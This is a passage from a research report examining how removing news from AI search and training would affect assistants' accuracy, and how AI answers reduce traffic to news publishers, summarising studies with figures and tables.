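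The values of s here are only illustrations, but they show why answers about local and exclusive stories would get worse first. These stories often come from a single outlet, and others that rewrite them may drop details. Non-English stories also have fewer substitutes, at least in the search tools that assistants use now.

The formula's estimate may also be too optimistic, because finding the wrong page can be worse than finding nothing. Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 errors by cause.

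| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the same subject with different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but garbled its final answer | 9.2% |
| The model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| The model confused people, dates or qualifications, or misread the right page | 11.1% |

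Search problems caused more than 70% of the errors, while misreading the right page caused only 3.3%, so an assistant that can no longer retrieve the right page is in the situation where these systems already fail most. These shares are approximate because three AI models sorted the errors by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them.

After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, the BBC reported that a town councillor had waited until after 17:00 to learn that his wife was safe. Asked when he learned this, Gemini 3 Pro did not find that detail and inferred 15:30, because the shooting began at 13:20 and the school stayed locked down for more than two hours. It explained this reasoning and listed four citations, so the wrong answer looked well supported.

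The test also shows that thin coverage can reduce accuracy even without a payment law. Accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions and 89–91% in the other five languages. In answers to Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language maritime sources put the figure at 10–12%, and a model that relied on them got the question wrong. Part of the Hindi gap has other causes. BBC Hindi published more local stories, which models handle less well in every language, and the researchers sent all queries from US servers, which may have favoured English pages.

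Search raised GPT-5's score by 15 points on the Hindi questions and 31 points on the English ones. Excluding news from the search would harm Hindi speakers less, because the search was already missing much of their news.

The closest published work to a removal experiment concerns Wikipedia. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) had six models answer general questions, first by searching an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia and then by searching a noisy collection of web pages with no Wikipedia content. Correct answers fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, compared with an average of about 60% without any search. The models made up for the poorer collection by searching much more, so each correct response took 3.6 times as much computing.

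This suggests that an assistant can work around the loss of an excellent source if many other pages repeat the same facts. But the questions were mostly about settled matters. Using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, and a seven-year-old archive would presumably do worse on today's news. The result on cost probably does apply to news. An AI company that excluded news would pay for any extra searches its assistant made to find substitutes, which would slightly increase the company's loss from dropping news.

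Researchers could directly test how losing credible sources affects AI answers by running a news-search benchmark twice, the second time without the most reliable outlets. This would be easy to set up because *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests how well models search for fresh news, already limits them to a fixed list of outlets, from Reuters and the BBC to Newsmax and Breitbart.

### Whether a model discounts a poor source

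An unreliable substitute for credible news does less harm if the model gives it little weight. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. After the model gave its own answer, the researchers told it that a named news site had reported a figure equal to the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and asked it to answer again. Half of the 132 news sites were reliable and half were not, and each group included famous and obscure sites.

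The models moved their answers barely further towards a figure from a reliable source than towards one from an unreliable source, whereas a sensible reader would give more weight to a figure from Reuters than to the same figure from a fringe site. In comparisons of a more reliable and a less reliable source on the same question, the models moved further for the more reliable one 51–52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. How far they moved had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link with popularity was stronger, but both correlations are so small that the models were mostly ignoring who had made the claim.

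Newer and larger models were better at rejecting figures that would make their answers less accurate, but no better at weighing sources. This seems to be partly because models do not use the information they have about a site's reliability. When asked to rate reliability first, they gave ratings that agreed moderately with those of human experts, but they still shifted their answers only slightly more for the reliable sites.

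The experiment left out most of what a real assistant does. No search engine chose or ranked the pages, and the model saw one claim at a time, whereas an assistant usually reads several pages that may contradict each other. The experiment partly addressed this by telling two of the models that the claim came from a web search, and the results were similar. It used only numerical questions, and the newest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

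In a working assistant, a search engine that ranks reliable sites highly can make up for a model that ignores reliability. Exclusion would weaken that protection, because the search engine can only favour pages still in its index. If the best remaining page on a subject is poor, the assistant has to rely on the model's own judgement, which was poor in this experiment.

Suzgun and colleagues give an example of this problem in a live assistant. The BBC reported that each episode of a Canadian television series cost less than C$5 million, or about US$3.6 million. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two reports with the correct Canadian figure and one in the *Harvard Independent*, a student publication, that gave "about $3.6 million". It answered C$3.6 million because that figure seemed the most specific.

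Instructing models to ignore unreliable sources does not fully work. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, models had to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one, but none kept it out of their summaries.

An assistant could also avoid the harm by saying that it has no good source, but searching seems to make models less likely to do so. Xie and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with ones that have no answer, such as who won a World Cup that has not taken place. Across nine models, search raised the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. Models declined unanswerable questions only 16–20% of the time when every page returned by the search seemed to offer an answer, compared with 89–99% when every page indicated that no answer existed.

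Few web pages state that something is unknown, so if credible reports disappeared and a few speculative pages remained, the assistant would mostly retrieve pages that seem to offer an answer. When Xie and colleagues told six models that declining was a valid response, correct refusals rose from 50% to 60%, and correct answers to the other questions fell by only 1.5 points. A company that excluded news could therefore use a similar instruction to reduce the harm, but not remove it.

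A good search can correct mistakes in users' questions. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events, for instance by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. The accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time. Grok 4 noticed only 59% of the false details but gave the most correct answers, because its search often found the real facts. Claude noticed 78% but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. The test was small and deliberately difficult, with 100 questions per model, all in English. It suggests that retrieving a credible report protects a user whose question is mistaken, even when the model misses the mistake, a protection that excluding credible news would remove.

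### Sources and accuracy in Google's AI Overviews

More than two billion people see AI Overviews, and researchers disagree about whether their sources are worse than those in ordinary search results. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, eventually in 243 countries. They found that AI Overviews linked to significantly more low-credibility sites than ordinary results did, and to fewer high-credibility ones. But their "low" category included sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium as well as those it rates as low. Only about a fifth of the sites in either set of results had ratings, and most of the queries came from research collections of general questions, not from current news.

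Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, dispute that finding. They collected 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, 7,583 of which produced an AI Overview. They scored each source from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines several sets of reliability ratings. The average was 0.732 for sources in AI Overviews and 0.611 for all links on the first page of ordinary results. Half the ordinary links led to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 14% of those in AI Overviews.

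That comparison is generous to Google, since users may pay little attention to links far down the page. The first ordinary link averaged 0.777, against 0.740 for the AI Overviews on the same searches, and the first five links were almost level with the AI Overviews. So on recent searches, Google's AI cites sources about as reliable as the links a user sees first. This evidence is stronger than that of Aral and colleagues because it is newer, uses queries people were making at the time and has ratings for about half or more of the links. However, half the searches were about sport.

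Blocking AI crawlers may already be keeping some credible sources out of AI answers. The New Jersey Institute of Technology reports that its researchers examined more than 14,000 search results and found that AI summaries left out information from better sources that restrict Google's AI training crawler. AI Overviews can still read those sites, so it is unclear why Google would leave them out.

Xu and colleagues also broke the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each one against the pages cited for it. The pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one of them, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%. One AI Overview stated that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Some of the unsupported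 claims may have come from videos and social media posts that the researchers did not collect. If all of those sources supported the claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%.

Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) summarises a study of 4,326 AI Overviews by the company Oumi, reported by the *New York Times*. The study found that 85% were accurate when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% after the switch to Gemini 3, but that more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. This result is closer to that of Xu and colleagues than it seems, because an average AI Overview contains about 13 claims and one unsupported claim is enough to make the whole answer imperfect. In the data of Xu and colleagues, only 42% of AI Overviews had support for every claim.

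A cited page can support a claim that is false. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between how faithfully an AI Overview reflected its sources and how reliable those sources were. If poor pages replaced good ones, Google's AI would probably summarise them just as faithfully. The share of supported claims might stay at 89% while more of those claims were false, and readers who followed the links would find pages that confirmed the errors.

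AI assistants have done worst on tests of whether they credit the right publisher. Aral and colleagues describe two such tests by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In the first, ChatGPT's search was asked to identify the sources of quotations and was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In a 2025 follow-up with several AI search tools, 60% of the citations were incorrect, and Grok's error rate was 94%. A newer version of Grok answered 95% of the questions from Suzgun and colleagues correctly in February 2026. The technology had improved, but the tasks also differ, because a model can describe an event correctly without identifying who reported it first.

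Suzgun and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often models cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. Suzgun and colleagues also report that an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found significant issues in 51% of AI answers about BBC content. That audit counted problems with sourcing and overconfidence as well as wrong facts, so the 51% is not comparable with the error rates here.

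### False claims and propaganda

NewsGuard regularly puts false claims from the news to the leading chatbots and counts how often they repeat them. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that they repeated them 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The rate was a little over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

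Much of the rise to 35% came from changes in how chatbots work. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that in the intervening year AI companies had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. A chatbot that declines to discuss the news cannot repeat a falsehood. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Perplexity went from repeating none of the false claims to repeating almost half, and that Claude had the lowest rate in August 2025, at 10%, followed by Gemini at 16.67%. Each audit is small, and the January one used only ten false claims. A rate of 16.67% would result from 5 wrong answers out of 30, so one answer can move a chatbot's score by about three points.

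The newest test, by the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, is more encouraging. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, August 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the chatbots handled the questions better than the search engines did. They also did better than the AI summaries above search results (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, 2026).

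The chatbots in this test could draw on credible reporting, because journalists around the world cover the war in Ukraine and a search about the monastery can find many accounts of who shelled it. The result therefore shows that current chatbots can reject propaganda when they can retrieve good sources, and exclusion would reduce their access to those sources.

A single published correction may not be enough to keep misinformation out of AI answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online, including some about wars and the royal family. Several of the models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its articles on the claims.

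Researchers and fact-checkers have two explanations for propaganda in AI answers, deliberate manipulation and a lack of credible pages on some questions. NewsGuard has documented Russian networks that target chatbots. NPR reports that pro-Kremlin outlets publish a great many articles, and that at least one now publishes more than before as propagandists use AI to write them. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested a false claim from one Russian operation that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Under the second explanation, an assistant that finds no credible page on an obscure question uses whatever page matches, and the only match may be a propaganda site.

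If an assistant dropped a country's newspapers because of a payment law, its sources would have gaps whether or not anyone was trying to manipulate it. Evidence from different languages is consistent with such gaps contributing to poor answers. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that ten leading chatbots failed more than half the time on news questions in Russian and Chinese, and did better in English. It counted refusals to answer as failures, as well as false claims. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the Arabic site of Russian state broadcaster RT was among the sources that GPT-4o mini cited most for Arabic questions after Al Jazeera.

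Manipulation could still play a part, since a network that floods the web will also succeed most easily where it has little competition. Full Fact's results suggest that gaps in credible coverage are not the whole explanation, because the models repeated some claims even after a credible correction existed. Manipulation and gaps probably work together, with propaganda succeeding most on subjects that few reliable outlets cover.

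Substitutes are also cheap to produce. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search tools cite, refers to a NewsGuard count of 2,089 news websites written by AI without disclosure. The people who run such sites and propaganda networks want AI companies to use their content, so they have no reason to block crawlers or ask for payment. If an AI company dropped the press of a large English-speaking country, foreign newspapers would still contradict many false stories about that country. Moldova gets much less foreign coverage, and an assistant that could not read Moldovan newspapers might find little to contradict the story about the sheep.

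## What happens to models trained without news

When an assistant finds no credible report, it relies on what its model learned in training. A company that wanted to avoid a payment law entirely might keep newspapers out of training too. Researchers have trained models with and without news, and most of the performance losses they measured were small. But their models were far smaller than those behind today's assistants, and most of their tests included few questions about the news.

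### What news adds to training

Newspapers record events months or years before textbooks do. They name people and places that few other texts mention, such as small-town councillors. Editors also check the prose. A model trained on a local paper's archive could in principle answer questions about who was mayor in 2014 and why the swimming pool closed.

In practice it might not, because models learn a fact more reliably when many documents contain it. For the same reason, leaving out one newspaper does little harm if other sites repeat its reporting. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by comparing how likely a model is to give the right answer and plausible wrong ones:

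truth ratio = likelihood of the correct answer / likelihood of plausible wrong answers

In the test, a model retrained without a particular Wikipedia article fills in blanks in that article's sentences. A ratio above 1 means the model could infer the fact from other pages, and a ratio below 1 means the fact was unique to the missing article. Other pages would usually let the model infer the result of a national election, but not of a council vote that only one reporter covered.

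To test fairly what news contributes, researchers need two models of the same design, trained on the same amount of text, one of them without news. Both models then answer the same questions. Simply deleting the news would also leave the second model with less training text, which could itself lower its scores. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which studied facts in Persian, included a check for this. Removing a similar amount of text at random left accuracy almost unchanged, as long as the evidence for the facts stayed in.

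In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues took a saved copy of a half-trained model, altered documents in the next batch where linked terms such as "Paris" and "France" appeared together, and repeated only that stretch of training rather than retraining the whole model. This did not always stop the model from learning the fact, so even researchers with all the training data cannot easily find everything a model learned a fact from.

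### Removing 1,158 news publishers

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of training without news in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The first trained on everything in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages. For the second, they removed every site that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the remaining text.

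| Percentage correct | All sites | Without sites that opt out | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Questions from *New York Times* articles | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

The differences between the average scores on the general tests, which cover subjects such as school science and common sense, are noise. On one test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the score rose by 5.3 points when the opted-out sites were missing. Training on newspapers is unlikely to make a model worse at this, so a single score can evidently move by several points by chance. The model without news publishers also did no worse on political claims or on facts that change over time, where news should matter most. Fan and colleagues concluded that newspaper articles "may not be as important as expected".

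That conclusion holds for their experiment, but removing a publisher's site does not remove all of its journalism. In the full collection, 0.35% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page. After the researchers filtered out the sites that opt out, 0.27% still did, often because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. The experiment therefore shows realistically what a company would lose by dropping publishers' sites, but it is a poor measure of what journalism contributes. FineWeb-Edu also keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, so it probably contained little routine news even before the filtering.

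The models were also too small to memorise much news. The questions about *New York Times* articles had four options, so guessing would score 25%. After correcting for guessing, the model trained on all sites scored about 5% and the one trained without news publishers about 3%. The gap may be due to chance, because a score on 1,000 such questions has a typical random error of about 1.4 points. DeepSeek-R1, a vastly larger model, answered 91.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the articles. It had also written the questions, which may have helped, but GPT-4o scored almost as well, at 89.8%. Removing news from the training data cannot make much difference to a model that would memorise almost none of it, and larger models memorise more.

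In a further test, Fan and colleagues added some opted-out sites back near the end of training, after the model had processed 1.6 trillion tokens. Adding nine medical sites raised its score on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding ten news sites, including the BBC and the *Washington Post*, left its score on questions from Reuters articles at about 65. But the collection held about 10 billion tokens from the medical sites and only 1 billion from the news sites, so news had less chance to show an effect.

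Models trained without the sites that opt out did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims that someone had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suspect that newspaper articles help models resist false claims. The gaps on this set of tests were smaller in models trained for longer.

### Training only on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) went much further than dropping publishers. They collected eight terabytes of text that anyone may reuse, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. The collection includes a few news sites with open licences but hardly any commercial journalism. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it.

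The model trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's Llama 1, on more than half the tests. It was strong on exam questions and weak on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking one of the common-sense tests to personal blogs, hobbies and sport, which are rare in their collection.

The rival models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers now train on far more text. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the tests. The open collection is too small for training on that scale, and the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Their work shows that a developer can build a respectable general model with almost no newspapers, but it can't show what newspapers add, because the collection also left out most of the rest of the web.

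### What general tests miss

A general test can miss a large loss of knowledge about the news. Suppose 2% of its questions depend on facts that a model would learn only from newspapers, and accuracy on those questions falls from 60% to 20%. The overall score drops by 0.8 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise in an experiment like that of Fan and colleagues.

In *Reading the News*, a Swedish study from August 2026, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann measured both kinds of knowledge. They took an existing model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on a mixture that was 70% news, drawn from 14.6 million articles that Bonnier News, a Swedish publisher, had printed since 1991. On a test of facts about Sweden, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, the model's score rose from 20.6 to 42.2. Its average on seven general Swedish tests fell from 58.7 to 57.4, so someone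 who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the news had slightly harmed the model.

The gain may not have come only from news, because a tenth of the mixture was other Swedish text, including Wikipedia, which raised scores on a general-knowledge quiz in trial runs. When the researchers trained a smaller model on the articles alone, its average on journalism tasks fell from 39.7 to 37.0, probably because it forgot other skills. One of the researchers also works for Bonnier News. Adding news to a finished model is also not quite the reverse of leaving it out from the start. Still, the result suggests that a model can lack many facts about a small country, and that the country's newspapers can supply a good part of them.

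A Norwegian study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), found a different benefit. Norway's government had asked the National Library to measure what copyrighted works add to language models, as evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words that excluded books and newspapers under publishers' control, then trained copies of it further on particular kinds of work. Each skill was scored from 0 to 100.

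| Skill | Starting model | After newspapers | After fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian grammar and usage | 38.3 | 58.2 | 41.2 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 37.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Total for all nine skills | 414.0 | 440.4 | 408.2 |

Training on newspapers raised the model's total score by 6.4%, and training on fiction lowered it by 1.4%. Improvements in Norwegian and translation added up to more than the total gain from newspapers, while world knowledge barely changed. The model seems to have learned careful prose from the newspapers rather than facts. The newspaper copy had more training than the starting model, which could have inflated its gain. But the fiction copy had the same extra training and got worse, so extra training alone cannot explain the gain.

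The Swedish and Norwegian results on facts come from different tests, which may help explain why they look contradictory. Half of the Norwegian world-knowledge score comes from a version of a school-science test, which newspapers would hardly help with. The starting model had also already trained on news, including 3.3 billion words from newspapers that were out of copyright or available for language research.

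When de la Rosa and colleagues trained models with equal budgets, adding all the protected works raised the total by 6.7%. The gain was only 0.6% when they started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Either the extra text mattered less to a model that had already trained on so much, or Mistral's training data had included similar Norwegian works, which nobody outside the company can check.

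The study also became an unplanned test of what happens when rights holders withdraw their work. After seeing the results, some rights holders reinterpreted the agreements under which the library had used their work, so the researchers removed the affected newspapers, about 1 billion words, and trained new models. These performed about as well as the old ones. Newspapers were valuable as a group, but the model could easily do without a few of them, as is also the case when publishers bargain with AI companies.

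### What opt-outs do to the training data

Developers get much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. For *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed its entire news collection of 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026. Monthly volume peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and dropped noticeably from about the middle of 2023, when many publishers began to block Common Crawl's crawler. Lazzaroni and colleagues do not claim that the blocking caused the drop, and some of the decline probably had other causes, since the peak came nine months before OpenAI announced its training crawler. They do warn that the articles collected since late 2023 may underrepresent the outlets that block Common Crawl.

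Blocking a crawler does not remove the pages it has already collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages in FineWeb-Edu that Common Crawl had collected before 2024. More than 20% of the text came from sites that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl's crawler from those pages. That is well above the 8% that Fan and colleagues removed, partly because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled only from the million most visited sites, which block more often. Developers can keep using the old copies, but over time these will cover less of what people ask about.

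The balance of sources may be changing too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection that FineWeb-Edu is drawn from. The share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Text from strongly partisan sites, which they identified by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, probably as a share of the text from rated sites. They also report much larger increases for a different pair of periods, 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing sites, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

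Blocking can explain only part of the shift. In September 2022, similar shares of balanced and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler (2.6% and 3.0%), so any change before then had another cause. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti make no causal claim and did not train a model on either release. They did find that partisan sites pair words differently. For example, "immigrant" appeared unusually often with "illegal" on right-wing sites and with "detention" on left-wing ones. A model might absorb such associations, but it might equally learn to write in either style on request.

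Developers can correct much of this, for instance by giving balanced sites more weight when they sample training text. General quality has not suffered so far. The share of FineWeb that the classifier rates as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

### Training and retrieval compared

Leaving news out of training does not worsen a model's answers about events that happened after training ended, because no model could have learned about them in training. Those answers can get much worse when news is left out of retrieval. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on the day's news scored 31 to 46 points lower when they could not search. No experiment on training data has found a loss that large on general tests.

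Retrieval can also make up for gaps in training. When Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the relevant *New York Times* article with each question, its score rose from 91.7% to 99.0%, cutting its errors by nearly nine-tenths. This was a best case, because the model did not have to find the article itself. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes relying almost entirely on supplied documents. Its method replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training, so that the model learns the language but few facts about them. A developer who worked this way would have little use for the facts in old newspapers during training, but would need access to current newspapers to answer questions.

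Training cannot make up for missing retrieval in the same way, but it may help a model use what it retrieves. A model that has learned something about a subject is more likely to notice that a page is wrong, and Fan and colleagues' result on misleading claims is slight evidence that training on opted-out sites contributes to this ability. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained without news is easier to mislead with a bad search result.

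The evidence therefore supports the conclusion, with very high confidence for current events, that excluding news from retrieval reduces accuracy more than excluding it from training. The numbers are not directly comparable, because switching off search removes every source, whereas Fan and colleagues removed publishers' sites from the training data but left copies of their content.

The effect on older facts is much less certain, especially for small countries and towns. The Swedish model's score on national facts doubled after extra training, mostly on news, which suggests that a model without such training would do badly on them when answering from memory. No published experiment has removed news from a model of the size that companies now sell, and such a model would have far more knowledge to lose than the ones Fan and colleagues trained. Retrieval would make up for most of that loss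 if the model could still search the newspapers' archives.

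## What happens to news sources if AI companies do not pay

Even if no law makes AI companies pay and every newspaper stays open to crawlers, assistants could have fewer credible reports to draw on. Publishers argue that AI answers replace visits to their sites and that this makes newsrooms shrink. There is strong evidence that AI answers cut visits, but weaker evidence that lost visits cut reporting. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI answers have become less accurate as a result.

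### Visits lost to AI answers

The best evidence comes from the randomised experiment on AI Overviews that Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that recorded their Google searches for two weeks. The extension changed nothing for 396 people, while for 374 others it removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary links up to fill the space. More than 95% of these two groups noticed no change or were unsure. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or got around it that their results are only suggestive.

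| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other sites per search, when Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click, when Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other sites per search, when Google produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row is a check, covering searches where the extension had nothing to remove, and there the two groups clicked about equally often. The April draft therefore put the loss of clicks at 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8% in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. People who never saw an overview were just as satisfied with their searches. Google has said the remaining clicks are of higher quality, but visitors in both groups stayed on the sites they reached for about as long.

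Google produced an overview for 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches was smaller, about 16%. The loss is probably smaller still for news, because Xu and colleagues found overviews on only about 14% of trending searches, which would mean a loss of about 5%. The experiment behind the 16% figure covered every kind of website, and only on desktop computers, so nobody yet has an experimental figure for newspapers.

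Wikipedia provides a larger but less controlled test. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but had not done so in Germany or France when the study period ended that December. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. After the launch, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

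Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss fell on American readers, their visits dropped by about 14%, close to the 16% in the experiment. The match may be partly coincidence, since Google showed fewer overviews in 2024 and launched them in other countries during the study. Effects also vary between sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments on Reddit rose after AI Overviews arrived, possibly because the overviews often link to Reddit.

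Chatbots reduce visits too, though more slowly. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study that followed 2,041 Americans who began using a chatbot regularly in 2023. Their searching did not change for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. The 500 most visited websites lost no significant traffic, but visits to the smallest sites, which number about 4.5 million, fell by 41.8%. Ads on other companies' sites also reached these users less often, and the drop was largest among the heaviest online shoppers, whom advertisers pay extra to reach.

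### What publishers' own figures show

Publishers report much bigger losses than these studies. Visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). A British trade body had forecast a slower decline. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reported that visits from Google to eight publishing groups fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025, and predicted that they would halve by late 2027. One quarter is a poor basis for a forecast, but a steady fall of 7.1% a quarter would come to only 26% a year, well below the 40% Chartbeat measured.

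These figures include losses from every cause, such as changes to Google's ranking, and cover only visits from search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reports that search, including Google Discover, supplied 19% of the traffic to 565 American and British news sites in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019. A site that gets about a fifth of its visits from search would lose about 8% of its traffic if its search visits fell by 40%.

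Total traffic has fallen far less than search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell 6% between 2024 and 2025, an ordinary drop for a year with fewer elections. Search visits fell 22% over two years at large publishers and 60% at small ones, but readers who came directly, by email or through apps offset part of the loss. Chatbots offset almost none of it, because they supplied less than 1% of page views.

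*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that visits to top American news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Part of that fall has nothing to do with AI, because the first month had a presidential election and the second was a summer month.

### From lost visits to smaller newsrooms

Most of the evidence on whether publishers employ fewer journalists as a result comes from job advertisements and announced layoffs. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) compared advertisements for editorial and other jobs at 30 large news sites before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Editorial jobs made up a larger share of the advertisements after the release.

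This makes it unlikely that publishers were replacing writers with software faster than they were cutting other staff, but it is weak evidence about lost revenue. Hiring was falling for both groups, and a publisher that lost a tenth of its income and cut every department by a tenth would show no difference between them. Job advertisements also don't record dismissals, and Zhao and Berman note that the period they studied came before AI search was widespread.

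Counts of layoffs do not clearly support the publishers' case either. Tobitt (2026), in *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US*, counted at least 3,444 cuts in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024 and 57% fewer than in 2023. The 2023 count also included around 2,000 Canadian jobs, but even without them the fall since 2023 is more than 40%. Cuts were therefore highest in 2023, the year before Google launched AI Overviews. However, fewer cuts can mean that newsrooms are shrinking more slowly, not that they have recovered.

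Individual companies give a range of reasons:

- Business Insider cut about 21% of its staff in 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, blamed "extreme traffic drops outside of our control", in a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the Dreier Roundtable. Its visits from search had fallen 55% since April 2022.
- The *Washington Post* cut about a third of its staff in February 2026, with the sports, local and foreign desks among the hardest hit. Its editor cited a steep decline in online traffic, according to Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs*. A former editor called the damage "self-inflicted", as Bauder (2026) reported in *Jeff Bezos’ mass layoffs at the Washington Post*.
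- *USA Today* told staff that it had to adapt to changes in audience behaviour, traffic sources and revenue, according to Press Gazette (2026).
- The *Telegraph* announced up to 100 cuts as part of becoming a "global, AI-powered" business (Brooker (2026), in *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*).

Business Insider is the clearest case of lost search traffic leading to layoffs, but its search traffic fell over three years, about two of them before AI Overviews. Executives also have a reason to blame layoffs on an outside cause rather than their own mistakes. And some publishers are growing. *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the *Guardian* planned about 55 new jobs in Britain, the United States and Australia, not all of them editorial. AI has probably contributed to job losses at publishers that rely on search and advertising, but nobody has separated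 its effect from that of the long decline already under way.

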